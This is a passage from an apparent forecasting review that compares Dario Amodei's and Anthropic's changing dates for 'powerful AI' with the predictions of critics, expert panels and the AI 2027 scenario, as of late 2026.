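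On the strict reading, no public model is powerful AI. The looser version in Anthropic's 2025 submission is closer to being met, partly because it names biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and so doesn't require judging the quality of a novel. The requirements still unmet are mainly in biology, engineering and reliable work over weeks. Outsiders also can't test companies' unreleased models. Axios reported in November that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

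Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have announced that the threshold has been reached. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically" fast since about the summer, and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He was now counting those years from the present, whereas his 2024 essay counted them from the arrival of powerful AI. He may have shortened the claim for general readers, but if he meant it literally, he thinks powerful AI is already here or extremely close.

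### Where Amodei's date has gone

Amodei's predicted date for powerful AI has changed since October 2024, as the table below shows. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he wrote that there was a decent chance it would arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance it would arrive in the next few.

The following month Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a slightly wider range of one to three years, with near certainty by 2035 (Patel, 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer".

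| Statement | Dates it implies |
|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest, with no latest date |
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A decent chance by January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | February 2027 to February 2029, and almost certainly by 2035 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Likely by June 2027 to June 2028 |

Amodei's personal forecasts are consistent if read as a range. A forecast that something could happen in 2026 but might take much longer isn't wrong if it happens in 2028. As the early dates pass, the earliest possible date has to move later, and moving it is not in itself an admission of error. On this view, Amodei's opinion has not changed since 2024.

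Amodei argues from a smooth and steady increase in AI's abilities, so after 20 months powerful AI should be 20 months closer. If it is still "a year or two" away, either progress has been slower than he expected or powerful AI requires more ability than he thought. The second seems more likely, given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics and coding.

Amodei's prediction has slipped by about a year and a half, measured from the middle of 2026 to the middle of his latest range. That is small compared with the size of the claim, since most surveys of researchers had put such AI decades away. Amodei also told Patel why he doesn't bet everything on one year. If Anthropic bought enough computing power for powerful AI in mid-2027 and the AI arrived in mid-2028 instead, "you go bankrupt", he said, as quoted in Founderboat's *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic* (2026). He evidently considers an error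 of a year quite possible.

Anthropic's own prediction has a tighter deadline, because "early 2027" ends in about March. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, usually takes months for a leading model. Further training and testing follow, so a model begun in January is unlikely to be ready by March. For Anthropic's prediction to come true, a model that it has already pre-trained would have to qualify as powerful AI.

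If the prediction fails for that reason, it will be partly because Anthropic changed its plans. Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), defends this kind of pacing and sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American in the summer that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call to slow down was genuine, and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". A delay of a month or two is modest, but it sets a company back in a race more than a statement does.

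Amodei's dates for curing diseases have also become looser. In one video from November he predicted cures for four major diseases in less than a decade, but in another he said "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes both and accuses him of using cures to market a more radical aim, replacing humanity with something "posthuman". Amodei has openly written that people should be free to change their own biology, but that is very different from wanting to replace them. The fifteen-year figure matters more for scoring because it moves his outer limit from 2036 to 2041.

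### How critics and independent forecasters did

In January 2025, Altman predicted that agents might join the workforce that year. The same month, Marcus predicted that companies would endlessly hype agents all year but that these would be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses. Marcus was closer to the truth for 2025, although programming was a larger exception than "very narrow" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. The ordinary productivity figures of 2026 are consistent with their view, but also with the early years of a faster change.

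On mathematics, the sceptics and the expert panels did worse. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving one of them, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year. One event happening despite a 4% chance doesn't prove the experts wrong, but they had also underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they seem to underestimate AI's mathematical progress consistently.

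*AI 2027* has so far come closest on AI research. In its scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and five times as fast in March 2027. If the speed-up grows by a steady percentage in between, it reaches twofold in about May 2026. METR found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in October, five months later. Counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the real speed-up took 18 months to reach twofold, compared with 13 in the story, or about 72% of the story's pace. This fits its authors' own estimate of 70% to 90%. The two measures differ, since METR looked at overall improvement on certain tasks and the scenario's figure is for software research alone. Its authors' published median forecasts were also later than the story's dates, so their forecasting looks somewhat better than the story alone suggests.

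Marcus has one more prediction outstanding, and it has better criteria than any in the leaders' essays. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet him that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the result. One task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had done this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Other tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, with little or no human help. These are close to Amodei's tests for powerful AI.
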